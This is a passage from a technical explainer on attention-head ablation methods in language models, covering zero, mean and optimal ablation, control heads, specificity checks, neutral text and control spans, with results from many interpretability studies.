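Any suppression heads among the bottom 50 would make the control less informative, because removing them should raise the answer's logit, and nobody would expect that to make the answers worse. Removing a head that raises the answer's logit from elsewhere should lower it, so unchanged answers would be evidence against the objection.

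### Strength, starting lead and number of heads

The strength of an intervention limits how large a lead it can overturn. Suppose the suppression heads together lower the false answer's logit by s at their normal strength. If their whole effect scales with α and nothing else changes, the false answer loses a further (α − 1)s, and the true answer overtakes it when

(α − 1)s > lead of the false answer over the true answer

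For L10H7 and L11H10, s is about 2.2. Removing them raises the false answer by about 2.2 logits, which can reverse only a small lead, while multiplying their effect by 5 lowers it by about 8.7. These estimates are rough because they ignore rescaling and the response of later components, but they help explain why removing the heads changed about 350 answers in GPT-2 small and amplifying them changed more than 4,600.

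The starting lead matters as much as the strength. Campregher and colleagues varied the wording of the two sentences in the prompt and counted how many of 10,000 answers were true. In the table, "plain" means a sentence like "iPhone was developed by Google", and "consider" means "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google."

| First sentence, second sentence | α = 1 (unchanged) | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
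|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider, plain | 2,186 | 4,895 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |
| Plain, plain | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| Consider, consider | 45 | 267 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |

Doubling the attention added 2,709 true answers in the first row but only 222 in the last, probably because repeating the same sentence form encourages copying and gives the false answer a larger lead. The table doesn't report leads, so this is an inference, but the unchanged model's counts support it. In the first row, true answers peak at α = 5 and then decline as the model outputs other tokens instead. By α = 100, it almost never gives the true answer.

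Ortu and colleagues found that models gave the true answer more often when the two competing answers were closer in meaning, as measured by the similarity of their word vectors. With no change to its heads, Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer nearly 45% of the time for very similar pairs, compared with about 30% overall.

The number of heads changed is a weaker guide to how much the output will change. Reversing one head changed most answers in Pythia-1.4b, while ablating five in Qwen3-8B lowered ROUGE-L by only a fifth. Xu also ablated five heads in OLMoE, where the right name's main competitor was often a function word or a punctuation mark, and this hardly changed how often the right name was the most likely token.

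## Does the effect come from the chosen head or from the ablation itself?

An ablation can change a model's predictions for reasons that have little to do with the head's usual role. The code may remove something other than the head, or the ablation may cause general disruption that removing many other heads would cause too. Juli Huang investigated both problems in GPT-2 small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*

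### Zeroing the wrong numbers

In GPT-2 small, each attention head produces 64 numbers at each position. A layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. Each head has its own slice of the list before the projection, but afterwards each number can depend on all 12 heads. A program that zeroes a 64-number slice after the projection therefore removes a little of every head's contribution and leaves most of the chosen head's in place.

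Suppose a layer has only two heads, each producing one number, 2 for head A and 1 for head B. The projection computes

first output = A + 3B

second output = 2A − B

so the layer normally writes (5, 3). Setting A to zero before the projection gives (3, −1), which is what head B writes by itself. Zeroing the first output after the projection gives (0, 3). This deletes part of head B's work and keeps part of head A's.

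Huang found the second method in an existing program and compared it with the correct one on all 144 heads. The prompts had the form "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3", where w1 to w4 were common English words, and the model had to copy the fourth. For each head, she measured how much ablating it lowered the log probability of the right word. The two methods' results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two random lists of five would also not overlap about 84% of the time, so the faulty method was no better than chance at finding these heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads.

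The remedy is to change the input to the projection instead of its output. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) does this with average values, and *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) does it with zeros. Researchers can also test their code. Huang's tests confirm that the intervention changes only the requested slice and that switching it off restores the original output exactly.

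### Accuracy near 100% and at zero

GPT-2 small copied the right word on 99.5% of Huang's 200 copying prompts, but it got none of her 200 addition prompts right, such as "Q: 7+5=". Accuracy on the additions is already zero, so it cannot reveal damage from an ablation, which is a floor effect. Accuracy on the copying task can fall a long way, but the model may lose much of its confidence before any answer changes, which is a ceiling effect.

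The average log probability of the right word in the copying task was −0.83, or a typical probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average. This would reduce a probability of 44% to 29%, and the right word would still rank first if no other word had more than 29%. A study that counted only flips could therefore find no effect from a head even if removing it lowered the right word's probability by a third. This is the strongest argument against relying on flips alone, though Huang does not report how many answers changed after each ablation.

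The floor applies to any criterion that requires the right answer to rank first before the ablation. A criterion that counts every change in the top-ranked token would still register a switch from one wrong sum to another, but such a switch is weak evidence about arithmetic. Log probability can still change at the floor, which is why Huang used it to select and test heads. The log probability of the right sum averaged −7.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%, so any change concerns an answer that the model almost never gives.

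### Control heads

Control heads show how much damage to expect from removing heads that were not chosen for their importance. Huang first split the copying prompts into two halves, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured those effects again on the other, held-out half. Chance had little effect on the choice, since the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974.

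She then compared the chosen heads with 1,000 sets of each of two kinds of control:

- **Random heads** are any five of the model's 144 heads.
- **Layer-matched heads** come from the same layers as the chosen heads, in the same numbers, but exclude the chosen heads themselves.

Four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect almost all of the later computation, so it matters that the control heads come from the same layers. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* matches its random controls only by the number of heads, so they cannot separate the effect of ablating these particular heads from the effect of ablating heads in those layers.

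| Heads ablated | Average drop in log probability on held-out prompts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The first range is a 95% confidence interval, and the other two cover the middle 90% of the control sets. Huang calculated the p-value as

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of control sets and k is the number whose effect was at least as large as that of the chosen heads. No control set of either kind reached 0.412, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001, the smallest value that 1,000 sets can give.

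This is good evidence that the effect is repeatable and that other heads in the same layers would not produce it, but weak evidence about what the heads do. Huang chose the heads for their large effects, and the ranking was so stable that they were almost certain to have larger effects than random heads on the held-out prompts. She also removed the heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so the experiment does not show what happens when all five are removed together.

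The heads themselves are another reason for caution. They are L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. An induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer, so the three in layer 0 cannot be induction heads, although induction is the obvious way to solve this task. Huang does not claim that they are.

### Damage to other tasks

If the five heads matter specifically for copying, ablating them should harm copying more than it harms arithmetic. Huang therefore subtracted one effect from the other:

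specificity = drop in log probability on copying − drop in log probability on arithmetic

| Model and run | Specificity of chosen heads | p-value against random heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 prompts per task | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 prompts per task | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 prompts per task | 0.492 | 0.001 |

In the first run, the heads' effect on arithmetic was about 0.27, or two-thirds of their effect on copying. The chosen heads' specificity of 0.139 was not unusual, since 77 of the 1,000 random sets scored at least as high. Huang had committed to the larger run in advance and reported it although it weakened the result. She concludes that the evidence for specificity in GPT-2 small is not robust. The chosen heads in DistilGPT2 did pass the test.

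Arithmetic is a poor comparison task for GPT-2 small because the model cannot do the sums. The test can show that an ablation makes an unlikely number even less likely, but not that it damages a second skill. A task the model performs well would be a better comparison, as would its loss on ordinary text.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this comparison on six tasks, including IOI, on which all five of their models beat chance. For each task, they used an automatic search to find the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered on at least half of the examples. They then zeroed this circuit and counted how often the model's top token was still the right answer. On most tasks, zeroing the circuit lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

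They also zeroed the circuits of the other five tasks and calculated

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. Ablating a set of components can therefore do much more damage than ablating random controls, and change many of the model's outputs, even when the set is not specific to the task used to find it. This does not show that copy heads are equally unspecific, because the circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks that many tasks need. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLP blocks and the other three were attention heads.

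### Zero or an average

The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates that output into two parts:

output on prompt x = average output + deviation on prompt x

Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its deviation from that average on a given prompt, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A large effect from zero ablation therefore shows that the model depends on the head's output, but not that it depends on the part that varies with the prompt.

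The later layers also did not encounter a constant output of zero in training, so they may respond to it abnormally. Zhang and Nanda raise this concern about ablation in general. Their evidence comes from adding random noise to the embedding of the second "John" in IOI prompts. The name movers then divided their attention almost equally between "Mary" and "John", which might only mean that they no longer received information about which name occurred twice. Zhang and Nanda therefore restored the clean values of the four heads that steer the name movers. This brought back the whole logit difference when the corruption had exchanged one real name for another, but only about half of it when the corruption was noise. The noise had evidently disrupted more than the information they meant to remove.

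Zero and mean ablation can give different answers about which head matters most. An informal experiment posted online in 2026 tested which head in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B drives a feature (a direction in the model's activations) that responds to repeated phrases. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, far more than zeroing head 6 did. Mean-ablating head 3 instead raised the activity by 7%, and the largest change was a 14% rise from mean-ablating head 2.

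This result covers one feature in one layer and doesn't show that the zero ablation was wrong. The averages came from prompts like those in the test, which all contained a repetition, so the averages may have preserved head 3's response to repetition. Wang and colleagues chose their reference sentences for IOI to avoid this problem.

Zero ablation and mean ablation often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops from the two methods. Both studies removed sets of components and measured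 performance on whole tasks, so the two methods may not agree on the effect of one head on one feature or logit.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for the replacement value that does the least damage. They distinguish two ways replacing a head's output can harm a prediction. Deletion removes information the prediction depends on, while spoofing inserts misleading information.

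Suppose the correct answer is "Mary" and a model depends on a single head to distinguish "Mary" from "John". Without the head's information, the model can at best give each name a probability of 50%. If we instead replace the head's output with its output from a prompt where "John" is correct, the model will give "John" a high probability. The second error is much larger, but the extra damage comes from the false information and doesn't measure how much the model needed the head.

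Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with one constant for all prompts, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a)

g(a) = average over prompts x of D(original predictions on x ‖ predictions on x with the head's output set to a)

where D is the KL divergence. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the head's average output and adjust it step by step to reduce g.

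They prove that no replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than a*. Zero ablation and mean ablation each use a single value of a, while resample ablation draws a at random from the head's outputs on other prompts. The expected damage is therefore either g at one value or an average of g over several values, and neither can be lower than the minimum of g, which is g(a*). The proof does not cover patching from a matched prompt, because that replacement depends on the original prompt and may still contain useful information about it.

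Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. The middle column shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each other method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agreed with the ranking from patching with matched prompts.

| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
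|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal ablation | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation could therefore have been avoided without giving the model any more information about the prompt. Li and Janson attribute this excess damage to spoofing. Because the rank correlation is also lower, a researcher who used zero ablation to choose heads for further study would often choose different ones.

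Optimal ablation also has limits. If a head always sends strong and precise information, there may be no neutral constant, so some spoofing will remain. The optimal constant might also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task, although Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks. The damage is measured as a KL divergence, which has no sign, so a name mover head and a copy suppression head could receive the same score. Researchers still need the logits to tell them apart. Backup heads can also compensate for the ablated head, as they do after other ablations.

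### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Even a well-controlled ablation only shows that a model needs a head, and other common checks don't settle what the head contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks involved arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence:

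1. **Necessity** means that zeroing the head damages the task.
2. **Decodability** means that a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output.
3. **Ablation reversal** means that restoring the head's original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer** means that moving the head's output to a different prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation there.

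In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on questions about adding or subtracting hours, and by at most 0.486 on any other task. Restoring the original output of the leading head, L0H0, throughout the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, and the task could be read from the head's activation.

Quirke then moved L0H0's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, and the log probability of the answer to the addition prompt rose by 1.209. A same-computation control, in which both prompts ask for the same operation in different forms, produced a larger rise of 1.338. The head's output must therefore have carried something broader than an instruction to add, such as the general context of the prompt it came from.

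The same-answer control tests whether a head carries only the answer to a prompt rather than the operation. Suppose that moving a head's output from the source prompt "What is 4 + 5?" into another prompt raises the probability of "9" there. For the control, the researcher uses a source prompt with the same answer but a different operation, such as "What is 3 × 3?". If this raises the probability of "9" just as much, the first result is no evidence that the head carries addition. Quirke's definitions leave it slightly unclear whether the control's answer has to match that of the original source or that of the receiving prompt, but the operation differs in both versions.

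Quirke reports results for this control on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with questions such as which of four numbers is largest or smallest. Moving the outputs of five heads between prompts with opposite questions changed the highest-scoring candidate on 9.9% of prompts. The right candidate ranked first on 64.5% of prompts, down from 73.0%. With the same-answer control, that share fell from 72.5% to 60.0%. Changes in the top candidate need controls just as much as changes in a score do. Here the control lowered accuracy at least as much, so the changed answers do not show that the heads carry the requested comparison.

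Another of Quirke's results shows why a test of specificity should include the model's output. Ablating L23H12 in the Qwen model lowered the log probability of right answers by 0.258 on arithmetic and by no more than 0.088 on any other task, so the head looked specific to arithmetic. In a larger set of arithmetic prompts, the ablation turned 9.2% of the greedy answers from right to wrong. But it did the same to 10.0% of the answers on the comparison tasks, mostly because of the time questions.

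None of the heads Quirke tested passed the transfer test, but Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method can also miss a real effect. Quirke added a vector known to encode a task to the Qwen model's residual stream. This raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The heads may therefore carry information that is too weak to override the instructions in the receiving prompt.

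The heads that Dahiya and Blondin selected in Pythia did better on a simpler test of this kind. These heads promoted the substituted name when given value vectors from another prompt, so they carried a name's identity between prompts, at least as measured by the logits.

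## What do neutral text and control spans show?

GPT-2 small cannot do the sums that Huang used as a comparison task, but it can predict ordinary text. Researchers can therefore check for general damage by ablating the same heads on neutral text, where the behaviour under study should play no part. In a separate check, they ablate a control span, a part of the same prompt that should not affect the answer, instead of the part they think does.

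### Ablating the same heads on neutral text

The usual measure is the model's average loss per token. Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and a rise of 0.1 nats means the typical probability of the right token has fallen by about 10%.

If an ablation stops a model from copying but hardly changes its loss on neutral text, general disruption is an unlikely explanation. If the loss also rises, the ablation may have disrupted later layers, or the ablated heads may also help predict that text. L10H7 lowers GPT-2 small's loss on ordinary text, so removing it should raise the loss even if the ablation disrupts nothing else. Ordinary text is also only roughly neutral for copy heads, because it repeats names and phrases.

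A null result on neutral text can mislead too. The loss is averaged over thousands of tokens, so an ablation that raises it by 2 nats on 1% of them raises the average by only 0.02 nats. An unchanged loss also doesn't show that the heads are used only for the task under study, since they might matter for arithmetic or translation, which may be rare in the sample. If the ablation worsens neither task performance nor the loss on neutral text, the heads may be unimportant, or other heads may have compensated for them.

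*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) makes this check an explicit criterion. Its method zeroes features of a model's activations that seem to signal ungrammatical sentences, and it uses well-formed sentences as the neutral text. The effect on the well-formed sentences must stay within a small threshold and must not differ significantly from the effect of zeroing random features. The threshold is needed because even a large effect may not reach significance when there are few sentences.

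### Copying and ordinary text in GPT-2 small

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the IOI study) applied the check to a large group of heads. The map uses only the model's weights to measure how well one component's write directions match another's read directions. It sorts most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into five groups. One group of 30 contains all five of the model's strongest induction heads and two of the three name movers.

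To measure copying, Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block, and calculated

induction gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

share destroyed = 1 − (gain with the ablation / gain without it)

The intact model had a loss of 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. When Wang mean-ablated all 30 heads, the losses became 12.41 and 11.76, so the gain fell by 94.7% to 0.65. Ablating each of five random sets of heads, matched in size and in the number of heads per layer, reduced the gain by a median of 1.9%.

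Nothing repeats in the first block, so it serves as neutral text within the same prompt. But even the intact model cannot predict random tokens, so the loss on this block is insensitive to damage. Wang therefore also measured the loss on 32 passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text.

| Heads ablated | Number | Share of induction gain destroyed | Median for random sets | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
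|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| L4H11, which attends to the previous token | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| Group without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Ablating the five induction heads removes most of the copying and does much less damage to ordinary text than ablating all 30 heads. It lowers the typical probability of the right token in ordinary text by about 9%, while ablating all 30 lowers it by about 40%, a loss increase of 0.51 nats. Some of that larger drop may come from the loss of useful copying and some from general damage. Wang does not report ordinary-text loss for the random sets of heads, so it is unclear whether removing any 30 heads would increase the loss as much.

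A similar experiment on MLP neurons does include that comparison. Wang ablated the 1,000 neurons that the map connects most strongly to the induction heads. In GPT-2 small, this raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.11 nats, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. In Pythia-160M, the increases were 1.42 and 0.09 nats, so the chosen neurons in that model do much more than support copying.

In GPT-2 large, the ablation fails the check. Ablating the corresponding group, 184 of the model's 720 heads, removed 108.5% of the gain, so the second block became harder to predict than the first. The loss on ordinary text rose by 4.8 nats, which reduces the typical probability of the right token by a factor of about 120. In GPT-Neo-125M, even ablating the random sets removed between 63.5% and 97.1% of the gain, and Wang presents that model as a caution rather than evidence.

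A result can pass a comparison with random components and still fail on neutral text. Wang also deleted two "induction-critical" directions from the residual stream of six models. In Pythia-6.9B, this destroyed 89.5% of the gain, while deleting two random directions destroyed 0.2%. But deleting the induction-critical directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of more than 5,000. The two directions are critical to copying, as Wang says, but also to predicting text in general.

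The outcome can also differ between models that receive the same intervention, so the check has to be run in each one. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes a direction through which a model's earlier answer influences its next one. Removing it at every position left at most 14% of that influence in each of 19 instruction-tuned models. Perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, rose by at most 9% in 14 of them and by 15% to 86% in four Qwen3 models. In Gemma-2-27B, it rose by a factor of 15.4, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell by 23 points. The added perplexity came from the first token of the text, which receives most of the attention in many models.

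### Choosing and removing a control span

A control span should differ from the studied span only in its relevance to the answer. It should have the same number of tokens, because removing more text usually does more damage. It should be at a similar distance from the position where the model answers, since attention often depends on distance. Its words should be about as common as those in the studied span, because a rare word may split into several tokens and attract attention for reasons unrelated to the task.

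The span must also not overlap with the answer in wording or meaning. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) selected irrelevant Wikipedia paragraphs for factual questions by rejecting any that contained the answer, the subject of the question, or other subjects and answers of the same type. They also rejected paragraphs with words close in meaning to the answer, as measured by word-vector similarity.

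The simplest way to remove a span is to delete it, but this also shifts all the text after it. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, so every later token gets a different position vector. In models such as Pythia, attention depends on the distance between tokens, and the deletion brings the text before the span closer to the answer. The measured effect then includes both the loss of the words and the shift in position.

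*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting a word with little meaning can change a model's top prediction. In one example, the model gave "complete" 14.4% and "significant" 12.1%. Deleting an earlier "and" lowered "complete" to 8.5% and left "significant" unchanged, so "significant" became the top prediction. The original lead was only about 0.17 logits, and some of the change may come from the shift in token positions. Such cases are not rare. Jiang and colleagues collected 150 words that the model had labelled irrelevant but whose deletion changed a prediction. Human annotators agreed that 87% of them were superfluous to the reasoning step.

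When Jiang and colleagues wanted to suppress a word instead of testing its influence, they zeroed its stored keys and values, the vectors that later positions match against and read from. They left the word in place, so positions didn't change. The word still receives some attention, because a zero key makes its attention score zero but not its attention weight. It contributes nothing, because its value is also zero. Later words in the prompt may already have absorbed information from it before the zeroing, and that information remains.

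Masking sets the attention weight itself to zero, and the head's other weights then grow so that they still sum to one. If a head gave the span a share a of its attention, every other weight is multiplied by

1 / (1 − a)

Masking a span that receives 20% of a head's attention makes the rest of the prompt count for 25% more in that head. Masking an irrelevant span can therefore raise the logit of the right answer just because the head attends more to the relevant words. Researchers should use the same masking method for the studied span and the control.

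### The Mary and John sentence with a filler clause

Suppose a researcher thinks that GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. The span to remove is the second "John". The original sentence has no obvious control for it, so the researcher adds a clause about the day:

"When Mary and John went to the store, as it was Monday, John gave a drink to"

"Monday" is a common capitalised word and a single token, like "John", and it is not a plausible recipient of a drink. Another person's name would be a closer match but would also be a possible answer, so it would no longer be irrelevant. "Monday" stands six tokens before the end of the prompt and "John" only four. To check whether distance matters, the researcher also tries the clause on the other side of the name:

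"When Mary and John went to the store, John, as it was Monday, gave a drink to"

Here "Monday" is five tokens before the end and "John" is ten. The researcher masks attention to one word at a time, in every layer and from every later position. If the mask covered only attention from the last position, information about "John" could still reach that position through words such as "gave". All the numbers in the table are invented.

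| Prompt | Masked word | Logit difference | Change from the same prompt unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | none | 3.5 | – |
| Clause before "John" | none | 3.1 | – |
| Clause before "John" | second "John" | 0.2 | −2.9 |
| Clause before "John" | "Monday" | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| Clause after "John" | none | 2.8 | – |
| Clause after "John" | second "John" | 0.1 | −2.7 |
| Clause after "John" | "Monday" | 2.5 | −0.3 |

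These results would support the researcher's idea, since masking "John" has about eight times the effect of masking "Monday" wherever the clause stands. If masking "Monday" had also lowered the logit difference by 2.9, the drop would not be evidence that the model uses the repeated name. It might come from the masking itself, or the clause might matter after all. If neither mask had an effect, the model might not use the repetition, or it might get the same information from elsewhere.

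The baseline for each masked run should be the unmasked run of the same prompt. Compared with the original sentence, masking "Monday" in the first version would seem to lower the logit difference by 0.8, but half of that drop comes from adding the clause. The researcher should also count how often each mask changes the argmax token, since in the study of stated confidence even blocking a control position changed it on some trials.

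### Irrelevant text still changes the answer

A control span can have a large effect even when it contains nothing about the answer. Dahiya and Blondin used the token after the first "John" as a structural control and found that replacing it strongly lowered the logit difference. Kukreja and colleagues studied the problem directly by placing different kinds of text before a question. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", they report these shifts in the logit of "Berlin".

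| Text placed before the prompt | Kind | Shift in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Useful | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random word | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Irrelevant | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False | −2.6 |

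In one example, a longer remark about computers lowered the right answer's logit almost as much as a false statement about the capital did. The averages over many facts are less dramatic, and the direction of the effect depends on the model. The "margin" in the next table is the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor.

| Model | Short irrelevant text: logit | Short: margin | Long irrelevant text: logit | Long: margin | Useful text: logit |
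|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.450 | −0.275 | −1.882 | −1.196 | +0.767 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.708 | −0.107 | −1.565 | −0.731 | +0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.515 | +0.330 | −0.477 | −0.788 | +0.955 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.525 | −0.528 | −1.227 | −0.897 | +0.690 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.376 | −0.324 | −1.724 | −1.263 | +0.683 |

In Llama, irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit by more than useful text raised it, while in Qwen a short irrelevant sentence raised that logit. The right answer's margin over its strongest competitor matters more for the model's output. In Llama, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 but its margin by only 0.275, so the strongest competitor's logit must have fallen by almost 1.2 as well.

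The right answer still lost support when Kukreja and colleagues put the irrelevant text after the question or in the middle of it, and when they used text on nearer or more distant topics. The effect stopped growing once the irrelevant text reached about 50 tokens.

The amount of damage depended on how the short sentences were chosen. The default was to use the most damaging sentence in a pool for each question. Random selection and a single fixed sentence still gave the same pattern among the model's components. A control span should be chosen at random or in advance, because searching for the worst case would exaggerate the effect of ordinary filler.

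### Copying without a matching cue

One reason irrelevant text has an effect is that copy heads read it too. To test whether they need the cue that induction heads rely on, Kukreja and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt:

A B … A

C B … A

In the second kind, B keeps its position and the prompt still ends in A, but nothing suggests that B should follow. Ten copying heads in each model kept 7% to 26% of their direct contribution to B's logit. For heads chosen because they match earlier patterns, the share was between −1% and 4%. Kukreja and colleagues call copying without a cue parroting, and note that one head can both parrot and match earlier patterns. Heads like these can raise the logit of "Monday" after a filler clause about Monday, even though nothing in the sentence suggests that "Monday" should come next.

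Parroting explains why words from the filler gain support but not why the right answer loses it. To investigate the loss, Kukreja and colleagues ranked heads by an intrusion score:

score = average over prompts of a · max(0, c_alone − c_filler)

Here a is the attention from the last position to the irrelevant text (the filler), and c_alone and c_filler are the head's direct contributions to the right answer's logit without and with the filler. A head scores high if it attends to the filler and contributes less to that logit when the filler is present.

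They then split the output of a set of high-scoring heads into the part from the irrelevant text and the part from everything else. The part from the irrelevant text promoted words such as "Computers" but added almost nothing for or against "Berlin". The right answer lost support because these heads now gave between 9 and 25 percentage points of their attention to the irrelevant text, and so contributed less from the question itself.

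The size of this loss of support for the right answer depends on the baseline. When Kukreja and colleagues compared the irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same number of tokens, instead of with the bare question, the heads still promoted words from the irrelevant text, but much of the loss disappeared. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from adding any text to the prompt, whatever its content.

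### Repairs that also remove useful context

Researchers who find an intervention that undoes the harm from irrelevant text still need to know whether it removes the influence of all text. Kukreja and colleagues recorded the outputs of the attention heads in the middle third of the layers on the bare question, then inserted them at the last position with the irrelevant text still in the prompt. This restored between 41% and 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen, the short text had raised the logit, and the restoration had no clear effect with the long text.

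The same intervention also removed much of the benefit of a sentence that stated the answer: 68% in Llama, 58% in Mistral, 33% in Qwen, 45% in Pythia and 87% in GPT-2 XL. The intervention mostly makes the model answer as if it had been given no context, which would look like a targeted repair if tested only on irrelevant text. Masking the same heads' attention to the irrelevant text raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17, so most of the harm does not come from these heads attending directly to that text.

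A narrower intervention did better. Kukreja and colleagues took the heads with the highest intrusion scores, excluded those that the models use to retrieve answers from useful text, and kept about ten per model, or roughly 1% of all heads. They then masked these heads' attention from the last position to the context. They chose the heads once, on simple factual prompts, and used the same ones on four other tasks, where they measured

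recovery = (accuracy with the mask − accuracy with distractors) / (accuracy without distractors − accuracy with distractors)

Adding one irrelevant sentence to maths problems lowered Mistral's accuracy from 66% to 38%. The mask raised it to 51%, recovering 46% of the loss.

| Task | Distractors | Recovery with about 10 heads masked | Recovery with 20 heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | Irrelevant quantities in a maths problem | 57.3% | 28.8% |
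| GSM-IC | One irrelevant sentence in a maths problem | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| HotpotQA | Irrelevant encyclopedia paragraphs | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| PubMedQA | Irrelevant medical abstracts | 63.3% | 35.9% |
| Average | | 56.9% | 30.5% |

Masking 20 heads recovered less than the smaller mask did because the larger set included heads that also read useful text. The smaller mask probably does little harm when the context is useful. In a test on factual prompts, masking 20 heads, again chosen to exclude retrieval heads, lowered the right answer's log probability by at most 0.024, whereas masking retrieval heads lowered it by 0.075 to 0.189.

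The average recovery of 57% is less reliable than it looks. In the paper's appendix, which compares all the interventions on the same PubMedQA settings, recovery on that task is 45.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%. The recovery figures also exclude every setting in which the distractors did no harm. In one such setting, a single irrelevant abstract raised Pythia's accuracy on PubMedQA from 62% to 66%, and the mask then lowered it to 57%. The results for the four tasks don't include a control that masks ten random heads, so they don't show how much of the recovery depends on which heads are masked.

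The mask's effect on a logit can also be a poor guide to its effect on the output. On factual prompts, masking ten such heads in Llama raised the right answer's logit by 0.009 with short irrelevant text and 0.015 with long text, about 1% or less of the drop the text had caused. On GSM-IC, the mask recovered 71% of Llama's lost accuracy. The tasks differ, and written reasoning gives a small change many chances to alter the text that follows, but the logit change on the simple prompts did not predict an effect this large.

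### Measuring the control itself

Filler has its own effects, so the researcher needs to measure a baseline for the control span before ablating anything. The researcher runs the prompt with and without the filler, records the logits of both names and the argmax token each time, and then masks the studied span and the control span. If adding the filler already changes the argmax token on many prompts, the ablation results apply to a different task from the original one.

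Using only one filler is also a weak basis for comparison, because the effect depends on the kind of text. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) tested whether instructions unrelated to a task can steer a model towards a chosen behaviour, and compared them with gibberish. Coherent but irrelevant text could produce some specific behaviours, such as always choosing option A, that gibberish did not. Length did not explain the effect of the irrelevant prompts, which were on average about a third as long as the task prompts used for comparison. A control made of random characters could therefore understate the effect of an ordinary but irrelevant sentence.

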